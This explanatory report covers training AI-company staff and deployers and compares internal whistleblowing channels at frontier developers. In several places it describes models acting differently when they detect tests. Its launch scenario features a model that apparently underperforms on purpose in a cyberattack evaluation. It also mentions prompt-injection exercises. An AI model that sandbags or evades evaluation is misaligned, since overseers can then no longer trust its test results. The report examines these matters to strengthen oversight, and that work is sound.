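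Changed conditions can do similar damage even when nobody intends harm. If 1% of a model's real use involves something missing from the tests, such as an untested language, the 3,000 passes are no evidence about 100,000 of the 10 million uses. The same problem arises if a model can distinguish tests from real use, because its behaviour in all 3,000 tests may differ from its behaviour with customers. When a company retrains the model, the count of passes strictly restarts from zero, although similar versions probably share many strengths and weaknesses. Navaie concludes that no finite set of tests can give comprehensive assurance about a general-purpose system, because the possible inputs are practically unlimited.

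Three thousand tests without a failure are still good evidence against a problem that would affect 1 in 100 ordinary users. An engineer who understands the calculation can tell people at a launch meeting what the tests have ruled out, which is more useful than saying that the model passed.

### How developers learn now

Some companies run their own exercises. Microsoft's AI red team, for example, has published practice exercises and lessons from testing more than 100 products. ARENA, an independent course in London that lasts about five weeks, teaches people who can program to build language models, examine their inner workings, train them by reinforcement learning and write evaluations. Its materials are free online. Fellowships such as MATS pair newcomers with an experienced safety researcher for a few months.

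These programmes involve a lot of practice, but they mostly attract people who already want to work on safety. A product engineer who connects a model to a company's email, or a director who sets the launch date, is unlikely to spend five weeks in London. A company that relies on outside courses may end up with a skilled safety team while everyone else remains untrained.

Reading incident reports is cheaper and can reach everyone, but trainees who know the outcome judge the decisions with hindsight. To reduce this, an instructor could give them only what OpenAI's on-call staff knew on 27 June 2026, before the Hugging Face breach, and ask whether they would stop the run. Trainees would probably find this discussion less comfortable than one about the finished report.

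Staff who keep up by reading research also need to be sceptical of it. In a pilot study, Navaie checked ten papers on AI alignment for signs of careful practice. Nine discussed their limitations, but none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its main claim. The result is only tentative, because the sample was tiny and Navaie coded the papers alone. It still gives engineers a reason to reproduce a published safeguard before relying on it, especially after what happened to the 12 defences against prompt injection.

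Older studies suggest that many practitioners knew little about attacks on machine learning. For a 2020 paper, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed people at 28 organisations, 25 of which said they lacked the right tools to secure their systems. Jaron Mink and colleagues took the title of their 2023 study, "Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy", from one of their interviewees. The people they interviewed lacked educational resources, struggled to judge the risk and worked in organisations that gave them little reason to try. Both studies are now mostly out of date, because their participants worried about images altered to fool a classifier and about poisoned training data, and few of them ran agents that could read email or spend money. Awareness has surely risen since then, but the organisational barriers may have changed less, because training engineers doesn't give them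 time to apply what they learn.

Course content also goes out of date quickly. Prompt injection, for example, did not have a name until September 2022. It helps to separate principles from examples, because a principle such as "find out who can write to the things your model reads" will outlast any particular attack. Each exercise can have an owner who replaces it when current models no longer fail it, and a serious incident can become a new exercise within weeks. If a company reviews its course only once a year, its staff may practise on failures from models it has already retired.

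### Crew resource management

Technical skill is not enough if the person who sees a problem can't get the person in charge to act. Airlines learned this in the 1970s. In December 1978, the captain of United Airlines Flight 173 circled near Portland, Oregon, for about an hour while the crew dealt with a landing-gear fault. The first officer and flight engineer knew that fuel was low and mentioned it, but neither pressed the point hard enough. The plane ran out of fuel and crashed short of the airport, killing ten people.

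NASA held a workshop on accidents of this kind the following year, and United began a full training programme in 1981. The method, which became known as crew resource management (CRM), trains captains to invite challenges and junior crew to make them clearly. In a typical exercise, a crew handles a simulated emergency while an instructor watches how they share information, then everyone discusses what happened. A common formula for a challenge is to get the captain's attention, state the concern, describe the problem, propose an action and ask for agreement. A captain is much less likely to ignore "We have 15 minutes of fuel and should land now. Do you agree?" than a remark about the gauges.

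*An evaluation of the effectiveness of the crew resource management programme* (O'Connor, Jones and colleagues, 2012) describes the US Navy's version, which covers seven skills, including decision-making, communication, assertiveness and leadership. Every naval aviator has ground training once a year, and an instructor assesses each aviator's teamwork during a real or simulated flight. The Navy adapts the course to each type of aircraft, so it had 48 related programmes.

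An AI company could rehearse a release meeting in a similar way. A junior tester brings ambiguous evidence that a model behaves differently when it detects a test, a colleague plays a director with a deadline, and a third person observes how they handle the evidence. CRM covers the conversation in which a decision is about to go wrong, and staff also need to know how to report a concern formally. The director needs the practice at least as much as the tester. O'Connor and colleagues cite a survey of 272 Navy divers in which junior divers were more willing to speak up than senior ones, so teaching assertiveness only to junior staff would have missed part of the problem.

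Researchers often judge such training by whether people liked it, what they learned, whether they behaved differently at work, and whether the organisation became safer. The Navy's programme did well on the first two measures. O'Connor and colleagues examined 51,570 survey responses and tests of knowledge and attitudes, and found that aviators thought the training useful, understood it and agreed with its ideas. But they found no good evidence that it had affected the rate of mishaps between 1997 and 2007. They could not compare trained squadrons with untrained ones, because every naval aviator has to take the course. The Navy had also not systematically updated the curriculum since 1999, although it had introduced new aircraft since then.

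Reviews of CRM elsewhere show a similar pattern. *Does crew resource management training work?* (2006), a review of 28 published accounts, noted that other industries were copying the training because of its supposed success in aviation, although nobody had determined its impact there. In hospitals, *A meta-analysis of the effectiveness of crew resource management*, which pooled results from multiple studies, found a very large effect on behaviour, but too little evidence to support an effect on patients' outcomes or over the long term. Teamwork training more generally also seems to work. *The Effectiveness of Teamwork Training on Teamwork Behaviors and Team Performance* (McEwan, Ruissen and colleagues, 2017) pooled 72 interventions with control groups and 8,439 participants, and found medium-sized improvements in teamwork and performance.

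The most encouraging evidence on outcomes comes from surgery. Julia Neily and colleagues (2010) compared 74 US veterans' hospitals that had completed a team-training programme with 34 that had not yet started. Deaths after surgery fell by 18% in the trained hospitals and by 7% in the others. The researchers did not assign hospitals at random, and the programme also included checklists, briefings before operations and a year of coaching. Training may have saved lives there because it came with new routines, as Cooper would expect.

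### What kind of safety training works

Burke, Sarpy and colleagues (2006), in *Relative effectiveness of worker safety and health training methods*, analysed 95 studies with 20,991 participants and sorted the training into three groups by how engaging it was. The least engaging methods were lectures, pamphlets and videos. Moderately engaging methods included programmed instruction and feedback on performance. The most engaging were hands-on practice and behavioural modelling, in which trainees watch someone do a task well and then do it themselves. All three kinds of training improved behaviour, but workers learned more and had fewer accidents, injuries and illnesses as the methods became more engaging. According to *Development and Initial Validation of the Safety Training Engagement Scale (STE-S)*, Burke and colleagues considered the most engaging methods about three times as effective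 as the least engaging.

Hands-on training matters most where the danger is serious. Burke (2011) describes an analysis of 113 studies and 24,694 workers in 16 countries, in which highly engaging training worked considerably better than lectures or web courses for severe hazards, but the choice of method made little difference for mild ones. This is probably because practice makes a danger feel real. If so, hands-on training could be especially useful in AI, where the worst hazards are abstract. An engineer who has hijacked a colleague's email assistant will probably remember prompt injection better than one who has watched a video about it.

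The more recent meta-analyses measure how much training achieves at each stage. They report effect sizes, usually the difference between the average scores of trained and untrained people divided by the standard deviation. With an effect size of 0.2, the average trained person does better than about 58% of untrained people. With 0.6 the figure is about 73%, and with 1.2 about 88%. *How Does Training Contribute to Workplace Safety?* (Bisbey, Linhardt and colleagues, 2025) combined 157 studies, and *The effects of industry risk level on safety training outcomes* (Hutchinson, Luria and colleagues, 2022) combined 100 samples.

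| What researchers measured | Effect size | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Trainees' opinion of the training | 0.92 | Bisbey and colleagues |
| Learning | 1.18 | Bisbey and colleagues |
| Safety knowledge | 0.87 | Hutchinson and colleagues |
| Use of the training at work | 0.61 | Bisbey and colleagues |
| Voluntary efforts to improve safety | 0.25 | Hutchinson and colleagues |
| Safety of the organisation | 0.20 | Bisbey and colleagues |
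| Health and well-being of individuals | 0.15 | Bisbey and colleagues |

Training has a larger effect on what people learn in the classroom than on accident rates, partly because accidents have many causes and training affects only some of them. Accidents are also rare, so researchers seldom measure them. Hutchinson and colleagues found only three studies that reported accidents or injuries, too few to include in their analysis.

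Better-designed studies have found similar results. *A systematic review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety training* (Robson, Stephenson and colleagues, 2012) covered 22 randomised trials and found strong evidence that training changes workers' behaviour, but insufficient evidence that it reduces injuries or illness. It still recommended that employers keep training people. Burke and colleagues did find fewer accidents, but most of the studies they used lacked random assignment, and employers that pay for hands-on training may also be more careful in other ways.

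Two of these findings are discouraging for AI companies. Bisbey and colleagues found that training had weaker effects when it aimed to protect people outside the workforce, who are mainly the people AI safety training is meant to protect. Unlike a builder who skips a safety step, an engineer who skips a red-team test doesn't risk injury. Training also had only a small effect on voluntary efforts, such as promoting safety or suggesting improvements. These efforts are central to a safety culture, and a course alone probably won't produce many of them.

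### Automation bias

Deployers face a different problem, automation bias, which is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced group was less affected, but its accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

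Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded in a 2010 review that automation bias affects both novices and experts, and that training and instructions cannot prevent it. Training can reduce it, though. In a small 2008 experiment by Manzey and two colleagues, some participants experienced failures of an automated aid while learning to use it. Those participants later checked its advice more thoroughly, although still not completely.

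Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The doctors worked through six cases and could consult a language model's suggestions. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three cases. That group scored about 73% for diagnostic reasoning, against 85% for the others. Since every doctor had the training, the trial can't show how much it helped, but 20 hours evidently left much of their tendency to over-trust AI in place.

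Deployers can therefore do more by combining training with changes to the work. Staff should practise on cases where their own system is wrong, preferably ones where the wrong output looks convincing. They can also record their own judgement before they see the system's output. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested several measures of this kind and found that they reduced over-reliance, although participants liked the most effective ones least. These measures also take time, which may cancel the saving that led the organisation to buy the system, so it makes sense to reserve them for decisions where a mistake would have serious consequences.

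### What a developer has to tell a deployer

Nobody can design cases where the system is wrong without knowing where it goes wrong, and a deployer depends on the developer for much of that. A hospital buying an X-ray model needs to know which hospitals' images the developer tested it on. More generally, a developer should tell a deployer:

- what the system is for, and which uses the developer has not tested
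- how accurate it is, including for particular groups of people
- the known conditions under which it fails, and how it stands up to attack
- what data it needs and what it can reach
- what checks people should make on its output
- when the model changes, since a deployer's own tests may no longer apply

The European Union's AI Act will make most of this compulsory for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. Article 13 requires instructions that cover a system's purpose, accuracy, foreseeable risks and human oversight. Article 14 names automation bias and requires developers to design systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of it. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

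These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (Council of the EU, 2026). The stated reasons include delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. Until the duties apply, many deployers will have to ask for the information in their contracts. A large hospital group can probably insist on it, while a small clinic may have to accept whatever the seller provides.

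### The EU's AI literacy duty

Article 4 of the Act covers AI literacy, meaning the skills and understanding people need to use AI in an informed way and recognise its risks. It has applied since February 2025 to nearly every organisation that builds AI or uses it at work. In its original form, it required developers and deployers to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", that their staff had sufficient AI literacy.

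The EU weakened this duty in 2026. The amendment came into force on 27 July, as law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains. Organisations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among their staff and others who operate AI for them, such as contractors. They must take account of these people's knowledge and experience, the setting, and the people on whom they will use the system. Under the new text, they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level of literacy.

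*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that strict obligations did not suit every kind of organisation and were a burden, particularly on smaller ones, and that AI literacy should be a priority for organisations whether or not they face legal penalties. The European Commission had proposed going further by replacing the employers' duty with one on governments and the Commission to encourage literacy. The EU's data protection authorities objected, and the final law keeps a duty on employers and also requires public bodies to help them.

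The old wording was already vague, which limits the practical effect of the change. A bakery that uses a chatbot to write adverts doesn't need the same course as a bank that uses AI to assess loans, so it would be hard to write one standard for both. But a breach is now harder to identify, because an employer that offers a poor course has arguably still taken a measure to support literacy.

Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *AI literacy* that employers need no certificate, standard course or AI officer. It suggests starting with the basics of AI, then covering the organisation's own systems and their risks, and finally training people for their particular roles. It also recommends refresher training and good records, because a court or regulator could treat a lack of literacy as a breach of the duty of care, especially if someone is harmed. NIST and ISO also ask for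 staff training in their voluntary standards.

Training records protect the employer, but an attendance list is poor evidence that anyone gained a new skill. An employer could formally satisfy the agency's advice with an annual video and a quiz.

### The hospital phishing trial

A large trial published in 2025 tested training of roughly that kind against phishing, the use of deceptive emails to get people to click on a harmful link or give away a password. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues studied 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a Californian hospital system. The hospital system randomly divided the employees into five groups and sent them ten different fake phishing emails over eight months. In four groups, anyone who clicked on the link saw a training page, which was either static or interactive, and either general or about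 the email they had just received. In the fifth, they saw only an error message.

On average, people in the training groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than those in the untrained group. The difference was statistically significant, but the wording of the email had a far larger effect. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a request to reset their Outlook password, while about 31% clicked on a notice about vacation policy. Training made almost no difference to the click rate for the vacation email. By the end of the eight months, 56% of employees had clicked at least once.

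More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who completed an interactive session were 19% less likely to click later than those who received one but didn't finish it. They may have learned something, or people who finish such exercises may be more careful anyway. Ho and colleagues lean towards the first explanation, because those who finished the static pages showed no such improvement. People who completed several static sessions became more likely to click, by 18.5% for each extra session. This may be partly because only people who kept clicking could complete several.

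The hospital group also required an annual cybersecurity course. People who had just taken it clicked about as often as those who had last taken it more than a year earlier. This comparison was not randomised, and everyone in it had been assigned the course, so it can't show how untrained people would have behaved. It suggests that any benefit from the latest course either faded within weeks or never existed. Earlier studies cited by Ho and colleagues found that improvements on security quizzes disappeared after one to five months.

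Defenders of training can reasonably point out that the trial covered only one organisation, and that the hospital group showed the training pages only to people who had clicked, so most employees saw none in a given month. Spending a few seconds on an unwanted web page is also very different from a morning of supervised practice. The result is consistent with what Burke and colleagues found about passive methods and doesn't contradict their findings about hands-on ones. In another study that Ho and colleagues describe, emails warning staff of the consequences of failing a future test worked as well as training. The benefit may have come from the reminder, which costs very little.

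Even a better course would leave a hospital exposed to phishing, because an attacker needs only one person to click. If training cut the click rate from 10% to 8.3%, 83 of 1,000 recipients would still click. Deployers of AI assistants have the same problem with prompt injection, and restricting what an assistant can read and send will usually protect them better than asking staff to be vigilant.

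The trial's design is also worth copying. Without an untrained group for comparison, the hospital might have credited its course with a fall in clicks that came from sending an easier-to-spot email in the last month. A deployer could test AI training in the same way by giving it to a random half of the staff first, planting a few known errors in the system's output and counting how many each half catches. In a hospital, someone would have to remove the planted errors before they reached a patient.

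## Raising concerns inside the company

People often keep quiet about problems they see at work, and a reporting channel has to overcome their reasons for doing so. A hospital that plants errors in an AI system's output can count how many its staff notice, but not how many they would have mentioned to anyone.

### Why people stay silent

In the mid-1990s, Amy Edmondson compared medication errors in eight hospital units. Over six months, investigators collected error reports from staff and reviewed patients' charts, and a survey measured how well each team worked. Error rates differed about tenfold between units. Edmondson expected the better-led units to have fewer errors, but they had more recorded errors. A second researcher, who had not seen the results, then observed and interviewed the staff, and found that people discussed mistakes openly in the units with high rates but feared blame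 in those with low rates. Edmondson concluded that the well-led units were probably catching and reporting more errors rather than making more.

Eight units is a small sample, and nobody knew the true number of errors. But the result gives managers reason not to take silence as good news. If nobody at an AI company ever questions an evaluation, that may be because the evaluations are excellent or because staff are afraid to speak up.

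Rank also affects how safe people feel speaking up. Ingrid Nembhard and Edmondson (2006) surveyed staff in 23 intensive care units for newborns. Doctors felt safer speaking up than nurses did, and nurses felt safer than respiratory therapists. The gap was smaller where the unit's leaders invited and appreciated other people's comments. At an AI company, the person in the respiratory therapist's position may be a contract tester who works with the model all day but has never met the person who approves its release.

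James Detert and Edmondson (2011) looked for the beliefs behind silence. They started with about 190 interviews at a large technology company, checked the results with an open-ended survey of people in many other organisations, and then built questionnaires to measure five beliefs:

- the boss will take criticism of a project personally
- nobody should speak up without solid data or a solution
- going over the boss's head is disloyal
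- nobody should embarrass the boss in front of others
- speaking up damages careers

People who held these beliefs more strongly stayed silent more often, even after the researchers controlled for other known influences on silence. Many had never checked whether the beliefs were true of their current boss, so a manager who welcomes criticism may still not hear any.

In survey research that Detert and two colleagues described in 2010, people cited futility more often than fear as a reason for not speaking up. Anonymity doesn't help someone who expects no response. It also doesn't help an engineer who has a doubt but no proof, which was roughly the position of the Thiokol engineers before the Challenger launch.

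### OpenAI's policy

In October 2024, after a public row over its non-disparagement agreements, OpenAI became the first frontier developer to publish its internal whistleblowing policy. That version was three pages long, while OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, has 13 pages. It covers employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. Under the policy, contract workers should go to their own employer first, unless the matter involves OpenAI employees or is an emergency.

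OpenAI divides concerns into misconduct and AI safety concerns. Misconduct means breaking the law or company policy, or creating a workplace health and safety risk. It includes fraud, harassment and intentional violations of OpenAI's rules on AI safety. An AI safety concern is any good-faith worry that the company's technology could harm customers, other people or society. OpenAI's examples include gaps in red-teaming, weak safeguards and failure to comply with its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework.

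A safety concern goes through these steps:

1. The employee raises it in ordinary discussion, for example at a launch meeting.
2. If that fails or feels uncomfortable, the employee can go at any time to the Compliance team, either directly or through the Integrity Line, which accepts anonymous reports. OpenAI says it cannot see data that would identify the sender, and the two sides can exchange messages through the line.
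3. Compliance reviews the concern with experts on the subject.
4. Compliance either concludes that suitable people are already dealing with the decision, or passes the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group (an internal body that reviews safety evidence) or the board's Safety and Security Committee.
5. Compliance tells the employee when the review is over.

OpenAI makes firmer promises to people who report misconduct than to people who raise safety concerns. Under its misconduct procedure, it aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. An investigator gathers documents, interviews people and tries to establish whether anyone broke a rule. OpenAI sets no deadline for safety concerns, and it states that their review is "not considered a formal investigation".

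The company justifies the difference on the grounds that safety concerns can involve honest disagreement and take a lot of context to evaluate, so the people doing the work can often resolve them best in normal discussion. This is reasonable, since two competent engineers may disagree about whether a test is good enough, and treating one of them as a suspect would discourage the openness that a just culture depends on.

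But the review is meant only to establish "whether the right decision makers are making or have made" the decision with enough information. An engineer could learn that the appropriate people had made the decision without learning whether it was correct.

The distinction between the two categories is also hard to apply. An intentional breach of safety policy is misconduct, while failure to comply with the Preparedness Framework is listed as a safety concern. An employee who sees that a team skipped a required test usually can't tell whether it did so on purpose. Finding out might take an investigation, but the employee can count on one only if the breach was intentional.

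### Ten days before a launch

Suppose that ten days before a launch, an OpenAI engineer is reading transcripts from a test of whether the new model can carry out cyberattacks. The model scored below the level that would require stronger safeguards. But a fifth of the transcripts include reasoning that the task looks like a test, and the engineer suspects the model did worse than it could have.

The engineer causes the first delay. Believing that a concern needs solid data, the engineer spends four days building a more realistic version of the test, but the results are ambiguous. It is now Friday, and the launch is on Thursday.

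The engineer tells the team lead, who says the launch group already knows about the problem. Neither the engineer nor the lead can easily check whether the group heard the full finding or only a shorter version, such as "some transcripts mention testing", without the figure of one in five.

That evening the engineer writes to the Integrity Line. Nobody has to reply by any particular date. Even if the misconduct deadlines applied, an acknowledgement could arrive on Tuesday and the 30-day update more than three weeks after the launch.

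Compliance staff probably can't judge a cyberattack evaluation themselves, so they ask experts, and the people who understand the evaluation best may be those who designed it. If an engineer reports a concern about the evaluation anonymously, staff have to send each question through the reporting line and wait for an answer. Anonymity may not protect the engineer much if only four people have read the evaluation's transcripts.

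Compliance may close the case after finding that the right people have considered the concern. The policy describes no way to appeal. If Compliance escalates the concern instead, the Safety Advisory Group might see it before the launch, but the policy does not require the company to delay the launch.

Nobody in this example behaved badly. A message in the right chat channel might have produced a good answer within an hour, and OpenAI encourages staff to try that first. But the formal route is for cases where ordinary discussion has failed, and by then there may be little time left. OpenAI could fix much of this by promising to answer concerns about a pending launch before the release, and by including those concerns in the file that the approvers read.

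### AIWI's assessment and California's SB 53

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit project that supports insiders at AI companies, reviewed OpenAI's 2024 policy with outside experts and sent the company 13 recommendations. AIWI judged in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) that the new version at least partly addressed eight of them, including three of the five it considered critical. It called the policy the most comprehensive that any frontier AI company had published. OpenAI told AIWI that it had begun the revision before receiving the recommendations, so they may not have caused the improvement.

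The role of Compliance is one of the improvements. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* had criticised the earlier arrangement of sending reports through the legal team that would also defend the company in any dispute. AIWI welcomed the change but could not tell how independent Compliance is of the lawyers and executives. It also found no route for appeals and no sign that OpenAI measures how well the system works. AIWI also credits OpenAI with the new deadlines but does not mention that they appear only under misconduct.

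Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has set legal requirements for these channels. They apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must:

- give covered employees a reasonable way to report anonymously
- update the person who reported every month on the investigation and on any action taken
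- share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, leaving out any officer or director whom the report accuses

Employees are covered if their work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and they can report a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk by thresholds such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists matching provisions on anonymous reporting and monthly updates in Illinois's SB 315.

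According to AIWI, OpenAI's policy meets the core requirements but does not mention the monthly updates or the quarterly reports. OpenAI may provide both, but employees reading the policy would not know to expect them. OpenAI opens its anonymous line to everyone the policy covers, a wider group than the law requires.

The law also does not match OpenAI's two categories well. It requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, so an accidental breach could violate the Act. The employee who reported it would then be entitled to monthly updates on an investigation, but under OpenAI's policy the same report is a safety concern and gets no formal investigation.

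SB 53 helps most when employees think raising a concern is pointless, because the company has to keep sending them monthly updates. It would do little for an engineer with only six days left to get a problem addressed, since the first update would come too late. It also doesn't cover many ordinary safety problems, such as a medical model that works badly for one group of patients, unless they involve a catastrophic risk or a breach of the Act.

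### Anthropic's narrower policy

Anthropic published a reporting policy in December 2025 and revised it in March 2026, and it still listed the revised version as current in early December. The policy covers only suspected noncompliance with the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Other wrongdoing falls under policies that Anthropic had not made public when AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) reviewed the first version.

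Under that version, anonymous reports went through software from NAVEX to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to Anthropic's president if they concerned that officer. The revision added more reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation, which should help people who have doubts but no proof.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, lets staff choose between at least two recipients for a report, one of whom must be an executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, correct any problem it confirms and keep a record. The board hears about all reports, confirmed or not, every quarter, and promptly about any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk. If a report concerns the officer's own conduct, at least one board member must receive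 it.

That last rule matters because the Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions to develop and release models. A complaint that a release broke the RSP will often concern a decision the officer approved, even if it doesn't mention the officer. An employee making such a complaint would do better to choose the other executive.

Anthropic promises to investigate safety complaints, which OpenAI does not, but only if they are about compliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). An engineer who believes that Anthropic followed the RSP and that the result is still dangerous could not report that concern under the policy. The RSP also describes the goals in Anthropic's safety roadmaps as "not hard commitments", so missing one would not obviously count as noncompliance. OpenAI's definition of a safety concern would cover both the engineer's concern and a complaint about a missed goal.

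Anthropic also shares its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, and lightly redacted ones with all staff who have regular clearance. Employees can then compare the company's account of a danger with what they have seen. Before July, everyone with regular clearance was to receive the unredacted version. Anthropic said it made the change because some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company.

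### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Much less is public about the other companies. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce the risks of advanced AI, scores whistleblowing policies out of 10 using public documents and companies' answers to a survey. The earlier scores below come from its *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025).

| Company | What it has published | November 2025 | July 2026 |
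|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A policy on reporting breaches of its RSP | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | Google's general code of conduct | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | A policy on misconduct and safety concerns | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Meta | A code of conduct and a harassment policy | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| xAI | No policy | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Google's code of conduct names several channels for raising concerns and forbids retaliation, and Google gave the Future of Life Institute further details privately. Meta's whistleblower policy isn't public. Meta told the institute that it was writing a procedure for staff to report AI risks, anonymously if they wished. All reports would end up with an internal governance group, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. The Chief AI Officer would have the authority to act on a report but may also want the model released.

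xAI said in its answers to Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025) that it had a policy but kept it private. It has also said that employees may take imminent threats to public safety to government agencies.

The institute did not score Microsoft. In its 2025 *Frontier Governance Framework*, Microsoft said that employees could report concerns about the framework through its existing channels, anonymously if they wished. In December 2023 Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, found that the image generator Copilot Designer could produce violent and sexualised pictures. Jones reported this internally, and Microsoft referred him to OpenAI, which had made the underlying model. Jones said that OpenAI did not reply. Microsoft later said that it had recommended that Jones use its internal reporting channels so that it could test the findings. Reports could stall between two companies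 in this way at any deployer that relies on another company's model, unless someone on the deployer's staff is responsible for following up with the developer.

The scores are too rough to rank the top three companies, and some conflict with the documents behind them. The institute gave OpenAI zero for anonymous two-way communication, even though OpenAI's policy promises it. Full marks for that item would raise OpenAI's total from 5.4 to about 5.6. The institute also gave OpenAI full marks for acknowledging reports and for giving feedback on time. If those two items counted only the handling of safety concerns, the total would fall from 5.4 to about 4.6. Each correction is at least about as large as the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic.

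No company scored points for tracking how well its reporting system works or for watching for retaliation in the year after a case. Only Meta scored for training staff to use the system. The institute gives zero where it finds no information, so some companies may do these things privately. But an employee deciding whether to trust a hotline has no published record of how many people have used it or what happened to them.

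### Formal dissent in the nuclear industry

Many US nuclear plants run an employee concerns programme, an office outside the normal chain of command where a worker can report a safety problem in confidence. Its staff look into the concern, bring in technical experts who were not involved in the original decision, and report back to the worker.

The programmes gained importance after events at the Millstone plant in Connecticut. In 1992 George Galatis, an engineer there, noticed that when refuelling one of its reactors, the plant routinely moved all the hot fuel into a storage pool at once, although its safety analysis did not support this. He pressed the matter internally for well over a year before going to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In 1996, while Millstone's reactors were shut down, the NRC ordered the owner to produce a plan for handling employees' safety concerns and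 to pay for an independent organisation to oversee it. The first of the reactors restarted in 1998.

An ombudsman for staff concerns is not enough by itself. The Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio already had one in 2002, when workers discovered that acid had eaten a large cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the pressure. The owner later admitted that the plant had put production ahead of safety.

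The NRC also has a procedure, called a differing professional opinion, for its own employees who disagree with a technical decision. The employee first tries to settle the disagreement informally, then submits the objection in writing. The agency appoints a small panel of people who were not involved in the decision, including one chosen from names the employee suggests. The panel writes a report, a senior manager decides, and the employee can appeal. If the employee agrees, the agency can publish the case.

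The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission investigates the technical question without accusing anyone, which is a good answer to OpenAI's argument that a formal investigation does not suit an honest disagreement. An AI company could do the same if it had enough experts outside the launch team.

The procedure is slow, however. In July 2013 Michael Peck, an NRC inspector who had worked at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, argued that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that the plant could withstand earthquakes on newly studied faults. The agency rejected his argument and, in September 2014, denied his appeal, and the plant kept running the whole time. Fourteen months may be tolerable for a reactor that will operate for decades, but an AI company might replace the disputed model several times in that period.

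A second NRC procedure, non-concurrence, would suit AI launches better. Before the agency issues a document, staff who work on it can decline to agree and put their reasons in writing. Those reasons stay with the document, and managers must respond to them before anyone signs it. The engineer with doubts about the cyberattack test could likewise attach a written objection to the launch file. The approvers could still go ahead, but they would have to answer the objection first, and the file would show that they had known about it.

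### Whether insiders should use internal channels

Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch have produced some of the best evidence that companies benefit from internal reports. They obtained records of more than a million reports from NAVEX, the firm whose software Anthropic uses, and compared how heavily US public companies used their hotlines. As in Edmondson's hospitals, more reports were a good sign. In a 2018 summary, they wrote that a one-standard-deviation increase in hotline use was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less paid in settlements over the next three years.

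The researchers could not assign hotlines at random, and companies that already treat their staff well may receive more reports and face fewer lawsuits. The reports were mostly about matters like harassment and fraud, where an investigator can often establish what happened, so the findings may have little bearing on disputed evaluations. Still, the study is evidence against managers' common fear that inviting complaints will lead to more trouble in court.

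Reporting a concern internally may help the company without being good for the person who reports it. AIWI quotes the National Whistleblower Center, a US advocacy group, which advises insiders to generally avoid internal channels, especially where the legal department handles reports. Company lawyers must act in the company's interest and don't have to tell the government what they learn. In some cases US law also gives less protection to people who have reported only internally.

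The most striking figures in support of this advice are that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) involved people who had first reported internally, and that 75% of successful SEC whistleblowers in 2021 had done so, according to AIWI. These figures don't show how much riskier internal reporting is, because that depends on how many people report internally without suffering for it. If *s* is the share of all reporters who go to their employer first, their risk of retaliation relative to everyone else's is:

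(0.95 / s) ÷ (0.05 / (1 − s))

If *s* were 75%, internal reporters would face about six times the risk. At 95% the risks would be equal, and at 98% internal reporters would be safer. The 75% figure comes from people who won SEC cases, so it leaves out everyone whose employer fixed the problem. In a 2011 survey by the Ethics Resource Center, a US non-profit, only about 2% of workers who reported misconduct had gone solely to outsiders, but that survey included many minor complaints, so it doesn't settle the matter either. A simpler reason for the advice is that an employer can't punish someone it can't identify.

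Staff have the strongest reason to go to the company first when a concern is technical and uncertain. A regulator would struggle to judge whether a model was deliberately underperforming in a test, especially in six days. The engineer's colleagues have the transcripts and can rerun the evaluation that afternoon. Most concerns are probably of this kind, and many turn out to have a good explanation. If staff took every concern to outsiders, they would lose the quickest way to correct mistakes, and managers would learn to withhold information from them.

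Internal reporting makes less sense when the people who would receive the report already know about the problem, or caused it. AIWI suggests insiders consider whether senior managers are likely to be unaware of the issue, whether the report conflicts with the company's commercial aims, and how the company has treated people who spoke up in the past. For serious allegations, it recommends seeing an independent lawyer before escalating them, even inside the company.

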